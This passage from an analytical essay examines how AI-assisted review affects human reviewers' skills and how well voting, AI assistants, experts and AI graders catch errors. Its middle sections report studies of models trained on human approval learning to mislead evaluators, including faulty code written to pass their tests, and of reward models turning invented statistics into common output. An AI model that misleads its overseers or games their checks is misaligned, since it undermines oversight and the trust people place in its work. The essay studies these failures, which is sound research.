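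*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a similar result from high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access they did worse than classmates who had never had the tutor.

People who haven't learned a subject also struggle to resist an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, according to Bauer. The experiment tested how they responded to the AI's suggestions, not whether using AI had damaged their skills. But people who learn to read mammograms with the AI always on may never become good enough to disagree with it.

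Experience does not reliably protect against deskilling. The Polish doctors were highly experienced, and their results still fell. The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills partly because they ignored the AI, which would have kept them in practice but also left them without its help. Their results didn't improve when they had the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use software meant to help them. Some doctors also found its sound signal disturbing.

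### A model of how skill fades

Singh and colleagues turn Bainbridge's argument into a mathematical model. A worker's skill, s, is the share of tasks the worker would get right alone. The AI gets a share α right when it works, and it fails with probability π. The firm chooses how far to involve the worker, from h = 0 (the AI does everything) to h = 1. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, skill changes in each period by

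(1 − π) × (α − s) × [φ × π × h − γ × (1 − h)].

Here φ is the rate at which the worker learns and γ is the rate at which skill fades. The first term in the square brackets is learning, which requires both an involved worker and an AI that sometimes fails. The second is forgetting, which increases as the firm leaves more of the work to the AI. Skill stays the same when the two are equal, which happens at

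h = γ ÷ (φ × π + γ).

With γ = 0.05 and φ = 1, values chosen only to illustrate the formula, h is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%, if the AI fails 20% of the time. If it fails 1% of the time, h is 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 83%. Better AI thus makes it harder for workers to stay in practice, because they learn from its failures and it fails less often.

Bauer uses the same formula with rough values for several professions. For radiology, with a failure rate of 10%, the result is 92%, and Bauer concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because Singh and colleagues count closer review as involvement, so a radiologist could reach 92% partly by checking the AI's reports more thoroughly. Bauer also chose a high rate of forgetting for radiology partly because of the Polish study, which Bauer acknowledges is disputed.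 The 92% is therefore a rough guess about one profession, too uncertain for planning hospital rotas.

The model is more useful for understanding why a firm might let skills fade. Suppose the AI gets 90% of tasks right when it works, the worker alone gets 60%, and the two together get 75% when the worker is fully involved. At 83% involvement, they get about 78% right. The firm would then lose 12 or 13 correct answers in every 100 to maintain a skill it needs only when the AI fails, which is once in 100 tasks. It will let the skill fade unless that one failure would be a disaster for the firm.

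This calculation assumes that the worker overrules the AI even when the AI is right. A reviewer who corrected only clear mistakes would do less harm, and the firm would have less reason to keep the reviewer out of the work.

Workers may also care whether a job teaches them anything. Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers can't leave invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can choose between firms, a firm may attract them with jobs that build skill, and it then has the most reason to invest in people just below the AI's level. The analysts at PriceWise wanted to learn skills that other employers would value, but the company narrowed their jobs anyway.

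Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps their skill however little they use it, which limits what we can learn from their model about expert reviewers. People at this level are the most likely to catch the AI's mistakes, and the Polish study was alarming because it seemed to show such people getting worse.

### How much does checking teach?

The formula seems too pessimistic, because it implies that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. A trainee lawyer who reads 100 well-drafted contracts and works out why each clause is there will probably be better at spotting a bad one.

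Bauer considers this possibility. Let κ be how much a person learns from checking a correct answer, as a fraction of what they learn from a failure. The involvement needed to maintain skill becomes

h = γ ÷ (φ × [κ + π × (1 − κ)] + γ).

With the same illustrative values for γ and φ as before, the results are as follows.

| AI failure rate | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
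| 10% | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% | 9% |

If checking a correct answer teaches a reviewer half as much as checking a failure, the AI's reliability hardly matters, and a reviewer who is involved in a tenth of the work stays in practice. If it teaches nothing, a reviewer of very reliable AI has to be involved in nearly everything. The disagreement about whether review wears away skill is therefore largely about κ, how much checking a correct answer teaches relative to checking a failure, which Bauer calls the most valuable quantity to measure.

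Bauer suspects that κ is close to zero and cites Dratsch's experiment, which is weak evidence for this because people can follow wrong suggestions and still learn from right ones. Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers is better evidence, and it suggests that κ depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer may learn a lot from explaining why a contract is sound, but probably learns almost nothing from approving it in ten seconds.

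If that is right, the design of the job could affect skill after all. A reviewer with a tight time limit, or with one page of a longer contract, has little chance to work out why an answer is correct. Fragmented error correction might therefore lower κ and cause people to lose skills they would have kept in a better checking job. An experiment could compare the two kinds of job, but the studies of doctors and programmers didn't vary the size of the task.

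### A checking job with training

Some companies and laboratories try to build their reviewers' expertise. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which people corrected AI-written descriptions of videos. The descriptions ran to hundreds of words and had to get details such as camera movements right. People can easily confuse a camera that moves towards an actor with one that zooms in, or the actor's left with the left of the picture.

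The researchers considered only people with experience in work such as film-making or motion design. More than 600 applied and took six rounds of exams based on over 150 videos. The top 3%, roughly 20 people, received a month of paid training. They practised labelling individual features of a video and could dispute any official answer. The best trainees then studied experts' corrections of 100 model descriptions before correcting descriptions themselves.

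The annotators kept getting feedback after their training. A checker, promoted from among the best annotators, reviewed every correction. Annotators could see the checker's changes and appeal them. They earned a bonus for work without errors, and checkers earned one for valid corrections.

This work involved reviewing AI output, and some of it was quite fragmented, since people labelled single features on a separate platform. But it gave them many more chances to learn than a job in which they press "approve" and never find out whether they were right. The arrangement also seems to have produced useful corrections. A model trained on the annotators' critiques as they stood after the second check could tell an improved description from the original 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% when it was trained on the critiques from before that check. Even these carefully chosen and trained people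 evidently left a good deal for the checkers to fix.

We can't tell from the results how much the annotators owed to the training, because Cen and colleagues selected them so strictly. Someone who beats 97% of the other applicants in six exams would probably have done well after a week. We also can't tell whether a year of correcting the AI's descriptions would have made the annotators better or worse at describing a video from scratch.

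Training on this scale is worth the money only if reviewers stay. Suppose a month of training takes 160 hours at $20 an hour, or $3,200 per reviewer. That adds 16 cents to the cost of each item if the reviewer checks 20,000 items before leaving, but $3.20 if the reviewer leaves after 1,000. A company that treats reviewers as replaceable will therefore find training a poor investment, and reviewers who get no training have one less reason to stay.

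### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers maintain their skills by regularly doing the underlying work without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also suggest that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Singh and colleagues mention employers that already do something similar, such as Shell, which requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

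Mitchell and colleagues offer these as sensible precautions but don't test whether they preserve skill. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that they do. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it, and it is far more than most employers would pay for.

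The best remedy may depend on what is fading. A radiologist who has stopped looking carefully needs a reason to look, while one who is forgetting what a rare tumour looks like needs to see more of them, and ten ordinary scans read without AI may contain none. To address the forgetting, a hospital could have the radiologist read a set of difficult old scans with known diagnoses and discuss the mistakes afterwards. This would take less time than a day of unaided work and probably teach more.

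Judging before seeing the AI's answer fits more easily into a normal day. Suppose a radiologist checks 100 AI-written reports a week at four minutes each. If the radiologist reads ten of the scans before seeing the AI's reports, and this raises the time for each from four minutes to twelve, the week's work takes 80 minutes longer, or 20%. The hospital then has a record of what the radiologist would have said alone. By comparing that record with later diagnoses over several years, the hospital could see whether the radiologist was getting worse.

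The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers also had to state their own view first, and they still did no better than if they had always agreed with it. But most of them knew little about the questions, so their first views were of little use. Judging first is more promising for people who have expertise to protect. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI, so experts may not enjoy having to judge first.

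Rotation can do harm if the employer moves reviewers to unrelated work. A reviewer who goes from reading scans to writing insurance letters gets a rest but loses practice at reading scans, with or without AI. Alternating between reading scans with AI and reading them without it gives the reviewer more practice.

### Is the skill worth keeping?

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

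Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, often faster than anyone can follow, and the user has to authorise what it does. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

In Chehade's example, the skill became unnecessary only because surgeons found another way to handle the emergencies that had required it. The equivalent for AI review would be another check that catches the errors human reviewers used to catch. A hospital with such a check could let its radiologists forget how to find those errors. Without one, it would be relying on the AI not to make errors its radiologists could no longer see.

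### Doctors and annotators

The doctors and programmers in these studies are very different from someone who rates chatbot answers for $15 an hour. A person hired to confirm product matches may never have had a relevant skill to lose. The people most at risk used to do the whole job and now only review the AI's version of it. For instance, a translator who once translated novels and now corrects machine translations eight hours a day could lose both income and skill.

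The studies also don't show that fragmented work causes the loss of skill. The Polish doctors carried out complete examinations on their own authority. If AI made them worse, it did so without the job design criticized in the deskilling argument. That would fit better with Mitchell and colleagues' argument about long exposure to automation.

A company that uses gold questions already has much of the data it needs to test low-paid reviewers for skill loss. It would also need to hide the AI's suggestion on some of those questions, keep the difficulty of that subset constant for a year or more, and track how each reviewer's answers change.

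Average scores could easily mislead the company. Suppose half of its annotators get 70% of the questions right at first and the other half get 90%, for an average of 80%. Over the year everyone gets five percentage points worse, and the company drops the weaker half. The remaining annotators now average 85%, so reviewers seem to have improved by five points even though each of them has got worse. The company would have to compare each annotator's scores with their own earlier ones, and try to test departing annotators before they leave.

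## Whether voting, AI assistance or experts can make up for weaker reviewers

A company can tolerate weaker reviewers if something else catches the errors they miss. It could have several reviewers vote on each answer, give them an AI assistant, or bring in experts or an AI grader. According to the last premise of the deskilling argument, none of these makes up for the reviewers' lost skill. To test that premise, we need to know how accurate each option is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

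### Five weak reviewers instead of one good one

Suppose five reviewers each judge whether an answer is faulty, and the company goes with the majority. If each reviewer is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five reviewers are right.

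| Each reviewer is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 45% | 41% |

If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is more reliable than one reviewer who is right 80% of the time. But if their accuracy falls to 45%, the vote becomes less reliable than the judgment of one of the five picked at random.

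A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer misses most of them, as many do, even though few reviewers are wrong about most answers overall. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If five people each independently had that chance of stopping a dangerous command, a majority would vote to stop only about 2% of them.

If one objection were enough to stop a command, the five reviewers would stop 52% of harmful commands. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of harmless commands, the group would stop about 23% of those. It may therefore be best to let any reviewer send a command to someone who knows more, provided that person has time to deal with the false alarms.

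### Why votes help less than the formula predicts

Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people from Prolific to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the five had made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so voting gave little more than a third of the improvement the formula predicts.

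Reviewers can make the same mistakes because some sentences are harder to check than others, or because of how the company runs the review. If the review form has no place to flag dangerous chemicals, five chemists will all pass an answer that produces toxic gas. If five reviewers ask the same chatbot, the company is counting one opinion five times. Persuasive errors have a similar effect, because an invented study with an author, a year and a sample size will fool most people who don't look it up.

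Suppose 20% of answers fool every reviewer, and each reviewer independently judges the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if all their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers couldn't raise this above 80%.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, tried a larger vote. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 3,177 pieces of research abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The researchers screened the workers with a test and removed poor performers along the way. Twenty people labelled each piece, but the best way of combining their votes gave the right label only 81.5% of the time. If the workers had made mistakes independently, their wrong votes would mostly have been spread over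 the four wrong labels, so 20 votes should nearly always have produced the right one, even if each worker was right only half the time. The workers probably made many of the same mistakes, though some of the official labels may also have been debatable.

OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled 83.6% of the pieces correctly on its own. He and colleagues tried eight ways of combining its labels with the workers' votes. The best raised accuracy to 87.5%, but only two of the eight beat GPT-4 alone. The workers were better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. GPT-4 is now an old model, and people might add less to a newer one.

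The design of a job therefore affects how similar reviewers' mistakes are, as well as how many they make. Detailed rules made people more accurate at judging wheelchair access, but if a rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. A company that relies on voting might do better to give some reviewers different tools, or to have some judge without seeing the AI's suggestion.

### Which rating errors a model can exploit

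When ratings go into training, some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose attentive reviewers prefer correct answers to wrong ones 60% of the time, because the wrong ones are often better written. Tired reviewers have the same preferences but click the wrong button on a random fifth of the comparisons. They choose the correct answer 56% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), so the reward model can still learn to score correct answers higher.

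It just needs more data. If reviewers reverse their choice at random a share ε of the time, a company needs roughly

1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)²

times as many ratings to learn the same thing equally well. That is about 2.8 times as many if ε is 20%, and 25 times as many if it is 40%. Careless clicking is expensive, but a company can make up for it by buying more ratings.

More ratings don't help with systematic errors. Suppose reviewers choose a wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time when the wrong one contains a precise statistic. A reward model that fits those choices gives the wrong answer a score about 0.4 higher, since 1/(1 + e^−0.4) is about 0.6. A million more ratings from the same reviewers would only make the estimate of that 0.4 more precise.

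Training can also make a rare error common. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain an invented statistic, and the reward model scores these answers highest. If the developers generate 100 answers to each question and train the model to imitate the highest-scoring one, about 87% of the answers it imitates will contain an invented statistic, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 answers does.

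Two equally accurate groups of reviewers can therefore be very different as teachers. Bored reviewers may click at random, whereas reviewers who all lack the same knowledge will tend to be misled by the same errors. Time pressure can have either effect, since someone in a hurry may click at random or use a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer.

### Did training teach a model to mislead reviewers?

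The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. The models either chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice, or wrote short programs.

They then hired people to judge the models' work from before and after training. Thirty-five people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the story answers. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

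Training hardly improved the models' work, but people approved of it 6 to 14 percentage points more often and caught far fewer of its errors.

| Task | Source of the reward | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories | Reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% |
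| Programs | Passing two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

People didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The programming task is an example of a systematic error. Evaluators in a pilot study usually ran two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in a standard set. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their tests.

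Later work casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the original researchers had cut the stories very short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so it could only reward answers for being convincing, not for being correct. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

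Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, this time with the full stories and a newer language model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the tests with people, so we don't know how many of the remaining errors people would have caught. They still think training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

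The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The flawed version is still relevant to fragmented review, because the reward model was like a person who has to rate a summary without seeing the document. But even that comparison is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

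### What people add to an AI checker

An AI system that makes different mistakes from its human reviewer could help that reviewer more than another human could. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a chatbot is lying, and had at least three people from Prolific answer each one. The majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

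The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the AI was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would beat the more accurate one, here the AI, by the smaller of these two shares. Accuracy would have risen from 65.3% to 78.0%. That's a big improvement, but the researchers had chosen tests that were hard for a model, and there would be less to gain on easier work.

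In practice, someone has to choose between the people's answer and the AI's without knowing which is right. When exactly one was right, it was the people's 45% of the time and the AI's 55%. A rule for deciding between them is therefore useful only if it does better than always choosing the AI's answer.

The table shows how much such rules added in this study and two others.

| Study | People's majority answer | AI alone | Effect of combining them |
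|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | −0.3 points on average |

Jain and colleagues got the best result by using the people's answer when the AI's confidence was low. They had the AI check each sentence 50 times, took the share of matching verdicts as its confidence, and set the limit at 62%. On the 280 sentences at or below that limit, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The researchers chose the limit because it worked well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but a range of other limits also beat the AI alone.

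Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar rules on a broader range of subjects, from graduate-level science to deception. People scored 19 percentage points lower than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes, and on the deception tests it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The study was also too small to show reliably that a gain of 0.4 points was real.

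Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

People therefore improved on the AI most clearly when their own accuracy wasn't too far below the AI's and the AI was less confident on the questions it got wrong. A company can check both conditions on a sample before it pays for human review. Most participants in these studies were not specialists, and Xu and colleagues point out that experts might have made a big difference on the science questions.

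### When AI assistance lowers the detection rate

A company can also show the AI's work to the reviewer and let the reviewer decide. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason. They shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence so that people wouldn't just copy the answer it was most confident in. In the second, the AI split the question into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about. People could edit these answers.

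| | People alone | With the AI's possible answers | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Dangerous plans caught | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people caught fewer dangerous plans. Across all the tests, on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when they worked alone, but only 20.6% when they saw its possible answers. With the second method, which used Gemini, people were right on 36.2% of the questions Gemini got wrong when they worked alone and 21.8% when they had help. On questions the AI got right, people did better with either kind of help. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the assistance caused these differences.

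If it did, a company could give its reviewers an AI assistant, see the same accuracy as before, and not realise that they now corrected 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes. The assistant would make weak reviewers look better by making them agree with it. It would be more useful to measure how often reviewers catch errors that the AI missed.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest that AI assistance can do harm when people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a blood test result then makes the disease four times as likely as its absence. A doctor who reads the result should be 80% sure that the patient has the disease. An AI system reads only the same result and also reports 80%. If the doctor treats this report as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the odds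 become 16 to 1 and the doctor is 94% sure.

In their model, a weak AI can make people less accurate if it relies on much of the same information as they do, because they count that information twice. It helps them only once it's accurate enough to outweigh this double-counting. If nearly all the information is the same, it's better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. An AI assistant is therefore more useful to a reviewer if it finds something new, such as a document the reviewer hasn't seen, than if it gives another opinion about the same page.

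The results of Jain and colleagues fit this. They tested nine versions of an AI assistant on the sentences the AI was least confident about. The kind of help that worked best was showing people only the AI's search results and quotations from websites. With it, people were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help, and they did no worse when the AI's own verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong. With quotations, a majority vote and the 62% rule, accuracy on the full set of sentences reached 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone.

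Later, when people from the same pool had more practice, those working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from working more slowly, since people checked about 25 sentences an hour in the first experiment and an average of about 13 in the later ones. Still, they seem to have got better at checking single sentences, which is fairly fragmented work, and that counts against the idea that small tasks always reduce skill.

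Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide hard questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, but on three deception tests, accuracy was 0%. If a chatbot might be deceiving someone about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced questions about gardening. These results come from a small set of questions, but more careful reviewers couldn't have solved the problem, because nobody was asked whether the chatbot was being deceptive.

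### When the expert is wrong

AI companies hire experts partly because ordinary reviewers can no longer judge the hardest answers. In some fields, the experts are now less reliable than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

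The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they took these back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that Astra had been right each time. A company that writes gold questions for a model this good could easily make similar errors in its answer key, and mark down reviewers who were right to agree with the model.

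Suppose an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 calculations wrong and an expert gets 60 wrong, but never the same ones. They disagree on 80 calculations. If the expert always overrules the AI, errors rise from 20 to 60. If the expert instead reworks the 80 disputed calculations and finds the source of the disagreement in 70 of them, no more than ten errors remain. The expert is less accurate than the AI but still very useful, because their disagreements show which calculations to check.

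Some mistakes take expertise to catch. Some of the weaker models in the test made errors that Chandra and colleagues think an expert would have spotted at once. For instance, two of them applied formulas for a five-dimensional problem to a four-dimensional one. Reviewers with no training in physics would have had little chance of noticing, even if five of them had voted.

The results also apply only to problems with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists still need to choose which questions are worth asking, and that the AI agents they have used don't share physicists' taste in problems. On work like that, an expert may judge better than the AI even if the AI is better at calculating.

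Experts can also contribute without doing much of the work. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), 411 finance professionals compared AI-written company reports. For each request, they chose the best of three reports and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. The questions were meant to take less than five minutes. An AI model then rewrote the reports, using either the written comments or only the votes.

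In a blind test, 100 other professionals preferred both kinds of rewritten report to the original that the first group had liked best. The comments led to more improvements that drew on financial knowledge, while the votes worked better for removing irrelevant material. So short, standardised tasks can make good use of expertise if people have room to explain what is wrong. However, Ling and colleagues measured professionals' preferences and didn't count factual errors, so a false profit figure could survive both rounds if nobody looked it up in the few minutes they had.

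### Who checks the AI grader?

The cheapest substitute for human reviewers is another AI system. It can read every answer in full and doesn't get bored when errors are rare, but it can make the same mistake thousands of times.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI compares models with its own staff on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, judging the results by the standards it applies to people. The leading models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. Those two lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a model can do very well on benchmarks and still fall short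 of that standard.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a company used one of them to choose between the model's draft and an employee's, the company would sometimes reject the better draft. In training, the same preference would be a systematic error, because the company would reward a model for qualities the grader already overvalues.

Using a grader from a different developer may help, but probably less than hoped. Shi and colleagues measured how closely graders' mistakes coincided, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical mistakes). Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while pairs of a model and people scored 0.41. A few people from Prolific were therefore a more independent check on an AI system than a second AI system was, although the people were slightly less accurate.

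A company can sometimes avoid relying on an AI grader's judgement. Chandra and colleagues considered having an AI system decide whether two formulas were equivalent, but worried that it would make mistakes. They rewrote the problems so that each had a numerical answer that a computer could compare with the right one. The rewriting took knowledge of physics, and they still later found that two of the questions were ambiguous. This method also wouldn't work for a graphic design or a piece of legal advice.

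For that kind of work, somebody has to test the grader. Suppose an AI system grades 100,000 medical answers, of which 1% are dangerous. If doctors check a random 1,000, they will find about ten dangerous answers. If the grader caught eight of these, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If the doctors instead write 200 dangerous answers and the grader catches 160, the plausible range narrows to 74–85%, at least for the kinds of error the doctors thought of.

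At 15 minutes per answer and $100 an hour, checking the 200 test answers costs $5,000. Paying people $15 an hour to spend three minutes on each of the 100,000 answers would cost $75,000, and they might well catch fewer errors than the grader. A good AI grader that a few doctors test regularly could be a real improvement on a crowd of hurried reviewers, in which case the crowd's deskilling would no longer matter much for this task.

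But the company would then depend heavily on the doctors. They'd have to know how medical answers go wrong, write errors that aren't obvious, and recognise when the grader is right and their own answer key is wrong. If they all overlook the same drug interaction, nobody will test for it, and the grader could pass every answer in which it occurs.

The company would also have to replace these doctors eventually, and replacements who have only seen answers already graded by the AI may never have learned what it misses. If trainees grade some answers before they see the AI's grades, this gives them practice and also gives the company another test of the AI.
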